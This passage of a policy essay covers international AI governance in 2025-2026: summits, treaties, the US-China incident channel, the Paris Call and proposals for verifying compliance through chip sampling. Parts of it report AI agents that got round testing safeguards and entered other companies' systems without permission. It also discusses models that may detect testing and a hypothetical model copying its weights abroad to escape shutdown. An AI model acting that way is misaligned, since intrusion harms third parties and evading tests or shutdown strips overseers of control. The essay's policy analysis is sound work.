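The bill may have influenced debate more than it changed the law. On 19 November Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who had supported Sobel's shutdown amendment, led a Commons debate and argued that regulation had fallen behind the technology, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

Burnham's language had also changed by the end of the month. On 29 November AISI wrote to him that AI abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain. The next day he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, and said a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had probably involved AI. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

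Burnham said he would use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek international agreement that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. The UK does not yet require frontier developers to do either, and Burnham did not announce an AI bill.

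## 2025 and 2026: why governments have not agreed on common rules

Burnham's plan for the G20 follows almost two years of summits and declarations on AI. Only one of the international texts, a Council of Europe convention, can legally bind a country, and it deals with human rights rather than frontier models. The United States, home to most frontier developers, is the biggest obstacle to common rules because the Trump administration rejects international regulation of AI. The governments that want common rules also disagree about what the rules are for.

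### Paris and Delhi

The third AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, moved away from the safety agenda of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The French government renamed it the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. The final text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025), gives priority to jobs, energy use and wider access to AI. This non-binding statement calls for AI to be safe and trustworthy but sets no duty to test, monitor or shut down a model. Olson wrote in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that the agreement does "almost nothing" to make the technology safer.

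About 60 countries, including China, signed the AI Action Summit statement, but the United States and the UK refused for nearly opposite reasons. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, while a British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. A tougher text might have persuaded the UK to sign, but it would probably have increased American opposition.

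India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 governments, this time including the United States as well as China, endorsed its declaration. The declaration was easy to sign because it relied on voluntary projects and set no rules on testing, monitoring or shutdown. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

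### Institutes, a convention and the UN

Government testers have made more practical progress. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network of testing institutes. Its members include the US, the UK, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China, and it dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. Members run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare methods. The network has no authority over developers, so it can't make a company hand over a model or delay a release, and its work doesn't cover shutdown.

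The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The UK, the EU and the US, then under President Biden, signed it. Signatories must also ratify the convention to be bound by its duties, and it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to take effect.

Article 16 requires countries to adopt measures that include monitoring AI systems for risks and, "where appropriate", testing them before first use. Countries must also consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights. But the convention gives no one the power to stop a particular model, and it exempts national security and most research on systems that have not been released. Countries can choose how to address the risks from private companies, so two countries could ratify the convention and still treat the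 same developer quite differently.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments, neither of which can make rules. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy. It had published its first thematic brief by September 2026. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

Governments at the UN also disagree about which dangers matter. Goldberg writes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that views differ most sharply between developed and developing countries. A government with no frontier developer may see being shut out of the technology as a more immediate danger than losing control of it. The shutdown in June 2026, which cut off users everywhere, must have strengthened the fear of being shut out.

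### The G7 after the June order

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has had a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers since 2023. Companies that follow it are expected to test their models, use independent evaluators and watch for misuse after release. The code contains no shutdown rule.

G7 leaders met in France in June 2026, days after Anthropic took its two models offline. European leaders wanted assured access to American models as much as they wanted safety rules. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saying it was "in our mutual interest" that people in allied countries could safely use the best models. Macron urged the group to regulate frontier models together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to SecurityWeek. Macron welcomed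 Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous but criticised its order as nationalist.

### The Finnish and Norwegian initiative

The summer's break-ins gave the talks a new subject. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is less than a page long. It cites systems that got round testing safeguards and entered real computers without permission, and it asks for three things:

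- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give evaluators enough access.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

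The appeal's wording is weaker than its title. It says testing must be mandatory, but it directs that demand at companies and does not ask any government to pass a law. It only proposes exploring the institution, and does not say which capabilities would trigger a meeting or what the meeting could decide. It says that AI must remain under human control but does not mention shutting a model down. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and creates neither an agency nor a testing regime.

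Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also preferred that model, inside the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN. That remark referred to Trump, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, under its British presidency, would take up the subject, because these groups are smaller and more focused.

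The first 22 signatories of the appeal came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The number of countries had reached 26 by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The original signatories did not include the United States (home to OpenAI and Anthropic), China (DeepSeek), Britain (Google DeepMind) or France (Mistral). An institution set up by the signatories alone could write standards and share expertise, but it would have no right to inspect most of the laboratories that concerned them.

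Von der Leyen signed the appeal for the Commission, but the leaders of only eight of the 27 member states were among the first signatories. The leaders of France, Italy and Poland were not. Uuk reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance and argued that regulation builds the trust that innovation needs. The EU has a practical interest in common rules because its law already requires much of what the appeal asks for, and common rules would put competitors elsewhere under similar duties.

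**The American position.** On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His remarks later that week show that he was also thinking about competition. He put the American lead over China at one to two years and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

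The organisers held an online meeting on 28 October with leaders from 31 countries, though attendance did not necessarily mean endorsement (Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu*, 2026). The meeting mainly led to more talks, in which experts from interested states will discuss safer use of AI and possible international mechanisms (Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*).

Canada has proposed a different body, a Technology Stability Board. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which the G20 countries coordinate financial regulation without a treaty. In November several research and campaign groups asked EU leaders to support the Canadian idea, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results for itself. A board of regulators would be much quicker to set up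 than an agency with inspectors, but its members could ignore its advice.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objected to seeking a global agreement. Negotiating one would take years, he said, while the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing hacking laws (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He wants prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. Hacking laws are difficult to apply to accidents, which weakens his case for prison sentences, but he is right that the EU needs nobody's consent to use the powers it has had since August. It can use them while the talks continue.

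### What China and the United States agreed

China did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian appeal either, although it had signed at Bletchley, Paris and Delhi. In July 2025 it proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation, to be based in Shanghai. At the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said China and the US had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

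Days after Trump's UN speech, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and reports that the leaders had agreed to use that name. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one still uses "AI". The difference in wording is probably harmless, but neither text defines "incident", and officials using the channel will need to agree on what counts as one.

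In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected to exchange "best practices" with China on testing models before release. He described the incident channel as a way for either country to warn the other promptly, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that quotes his speech. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

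None of this limits what a developer may build or release, and the two governments are still competing over the hardware. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The leaders announced no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, The Straits Times). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

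Still, the contacts show that the administration will exchange warnings and testing methods with its main rival, even though it opposes an international body and common regulation. Proposals limited to such exchanges have a better chance of US support.

### The Paris Call

Macron brought about 50 leaders, executives and researchers together by video on 9 November 2026, including Bessent, Burnham and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Arab 48 found no official EU representative on the list of participants, even though the EU has the only binding rules of this kind that cover a whole continent's market.

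The resulting Paris Call for AI safety and security is the first of these international texts to ask developers for a shutdown capability. Its signatories also support independent evaluations, early warnings of cyberattacks and loss of control, and a public collection of test results in a standard format, without sensitive details. Such a collection would let outsiders compare models, which they can rarely do when each company chooses its own tests.

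The six countries that signed were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta, whose models had also broken into other companies' systems, did not sign, and neither did the American and Chinese governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the supporters, but Japan is not on the list of signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

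The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up. What happened to the Seoul commitments supports his view.

| | Does it bind anyone? | Testing | Monitoring or incident reports | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
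| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No duty | No duty | No |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | No duty | No duty | No |
| Network of testing institutes | No | Joint exercises and shared methods | No duty | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it, once in force | "Where appropriate", before first use | Monitoring for risks | No order against a model; countries consider banning some uses |
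| UN panel and dialogue | No | Evidence and discussion only | Evidence and discussion only | No |
| G7 code of conduct | No | Internal and independent | Watching for misuse after release | No |
| Finnish and Norwegian appeal | No | Before release, by independent evaluators | Shared reports of serious incidents | No |
| US–China dialogue and channel | No enforceable duty | Exchange of methods expected | Warnings between governments | No |
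| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Independent evaluation | Early warnings and shared incident reports | Developers build the means |

Supporters of common rules hope the American elections will help. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, von der Leyen said working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. That chance is limited while Trump is in office, because the president negotiates for the United States and two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. Congress can do more by passing national rules that other countries could match.

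### Can national rules work alone?

The first argument against relying on national rules is that governments have limited control over models developed abroad. The British government was referring to such models when it said that it "cannot simply turn AI off". Even the EU can restrict a model only on its own market.

Published weights weaken national rules further. Suppose the United States stopped an American company from publishing a model that could find software flaws as well as Mythos does, and a Chinese company published an equally capable one eight months later. The American rule would have delayed the publication of such a model by eight months. Software companies could use that time to fix flaws, as they did under Project Glasswing, but a country that wanted permanent protection would need the other developer's government to act too.

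Fear of losing a race gives governments a reason not to adopt national rules at all. Anthropic cited this fear when it dropped its pledge to pause, and Trump cites it against regulation in general. It is a strong argument against a pause but a much weaker one against testing. If officials reviewed every American model for 30 days before release, as Trump's June order allows, the public would get each model a month later. Trump estimates that the United States leads by at least a year, so it would still be about 11 months ahead, and developers could work on their next models during the review. Reporting incidents would slow developers even less. A country can therefore require testing and incident reports without waiting for its rivals, but for most governments a long pause makes sense only if others pause too.

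However, very few companies develop frontier models, and most of them are American. The EU's office for the most capable models deals with about a dozen developers. A government can supervise companies under its jurisdiction without an international agreement. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, one national law would cover most of the world's leading models, including the versions that foreigners use.

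With the June order, the US government used such jurisdiction to stop two models worldwide within hours, without asking any other country. The order worked because Anthropic is an American company that ran the models itself and chose to obey. Britain could not have done the same to Anthropic, and the United States could not have done it to DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. The case supports the claim that American rules can control models hosted in America, but those models are only part of the problem, though a large part.

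The EU has a different kind of leverage, based on fines and access to a rich market. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the EU's questions in November even though the incidents happened in American laboratories. A company that changes its testing to satisfy the EU will probably use the safer method for every customer, because it trains one model for all of them.

The British statement is therefore only partly right. National rules are enough for much of the testing and monitoring of hosted models, especially if the United States adopts them, but not for weights published abroad, a rival government's secret models, or a long halt in development.

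### What each route to coordination would need

**An emergency contact line** requires the least from governments. Each must name officials who can answer at any hour and agree on which incidents justify a call. Neither has to reveal how its models work or change its law, which is probably why the US and China could agree on one. But governments can pass on only what they know. A line between Washington and Beijing would have carried no warning during the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet linked the attack to its own agents. The line would work better if US federal law required developers to report incidents quickly.

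**A common incident form** would deal with part of that. The EU, New York and California have different deadlines and definitions, but governments could keep their own deadlines and still accept one form. The form would list the model, the systems it entered, the countries affected and whether the model was still running. Governments would have to agree to include tests and near misses, or the form would miss the incidents that started the discussion. They would also need rules on secrecy, since Britain's planned rules on sharing such information, for example, exclude China.

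If regulators **recognised each other's tests**, a company could have a model examined once instead of in every market. Products such as lifts already work this way inside the EU. But the British and American institutes produce evidence about a particular version of a model, sometimes with its safeguards removed, rather than certificates that another country could accept. A European official relying on that evidence would need to see the methods and raw results, and be sure that the company released the same version. The Cabinet Office's new *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* takes a small step towards this by promising to share testing practice between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart.

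Access to models is another difficulty. British testers did not get Anthropic's latest model in September, so they had no results for other countries to recognise. Recognition would require a promise that each partner's institute can test a model, or at least see the test results, even when the developer's government would prefer not to share the model abroad.

**Shared thresholds** are easy to agree on if they measure computing power but hard if they measure danger. The EU and the American states could quickly settle on a single number between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but it would not cover small, capable models. Ministers promised at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, but they did not do so. One such threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended power grid without help. To apply it, governments would have to use the same test, trust the result even when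 a model may have detected that it is being tested, and agree on what happens next. The NSA's tests of cyber ability are classified, so other countries might learn only whether a model had crossed the threshold.

**A treaty with verification** needs all of this, and the US and China would also both have to join, allow some form of inspection, and accept consequences for cheating. Nobody has come close to negotiating one. A treaty is hardly necessary for rules that place little burden on a country, such as incident reporting, but it becomes important for rules that a country would gain by secretly breaking.

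### Stopping an escaped model across borders

If a model copied its weights from a laboratory in California to rented servers in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil, the developer could stop its own servers, but the three copies would keep running. Someone would have to find them, persuade officials in three countries that the danger was real, and get the data centres to stop the copies, ideally at the same time so that one could not replace another.

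A phone call won't help much if the Irish official has no power over the data centre. The operator might cooperate voluntarily, or it might worry about cutting off its other customers. Sobel's rejected amendment would have addressed this situation in Britain, and SB 1047's duty on computing clusters would have helped in California. An international response to loss of control therefore depends partly on national shutdown rules, which countries can write before they agree on anything else.

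Two reports from RAND, an American research organisation, examine how to respond if people lose control of an AI system. Somani and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend that governments and developers prepare to detect an incident, raise the alarm and contain the system. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assesses three options for use if containment fails: a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the escaped system. None is reliable, and the first two would themselves do enormous damage.

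That is a good argument for acting early, but it gives little indication of how likely such an escape is. The agents in the July incidents entered other companies' systems but, as far as anyone knows, did not set up lasting copies of their own weights there. A plan for the more ordinary case, in which a company is slow to notice what its agents are doing on someone else's servers, would probably be used sooner.

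### Could anyone check a treaty?

Most verification proposals involve counting chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that each record matched a training run the country had declared.

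The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 16,000 of them, or 1.6 per cent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance that they miss all of the guilty ones is:

(1 − 0.016)^n

With 186 chips, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that nobody can forge the records and that the country has declared all its chips. If the 16,000 chips are in a secret building, inspecting all one million declared chips would not find them. Inspectors would then need sales records, satellite images, power data or informants. A secret site of that size, with chips like Nvidia's H100, would use roughly 20 megawatts, which is hard but not impossible to hide among ordinary data centres and factories.

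*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at RAND, combines six verification methods so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, but that much of the technology still has to be built and tested against determined attackers. They also warn that the monitoring could be abused to concentrate power.

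The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its 2025 draft agreement would ban training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A hidden cluster below the monitoring limit could not break the training ban quickly, because 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations.

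However, sixteen chips fit in two ordinary servers, so inspectors would have to deal with universities, hospitals and small companies as well as a few giant data centres. Someone might also link many small clusters over the internet. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so the draft would also restrict some research. Research is far harder to detect than a building full of chips, and policing it is far more intrusive.

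A narrower agreement would be easier to check. If the US and China promised only to test models before release, each could see when the other's companies released a model and ask for evidence of the tests, without having to find secret data centres. The agreement would not cover models that a company or an army used only internally, as OpenAI did with its prototype, but it could start with the exchange of testing methods that Bessent has already announced.
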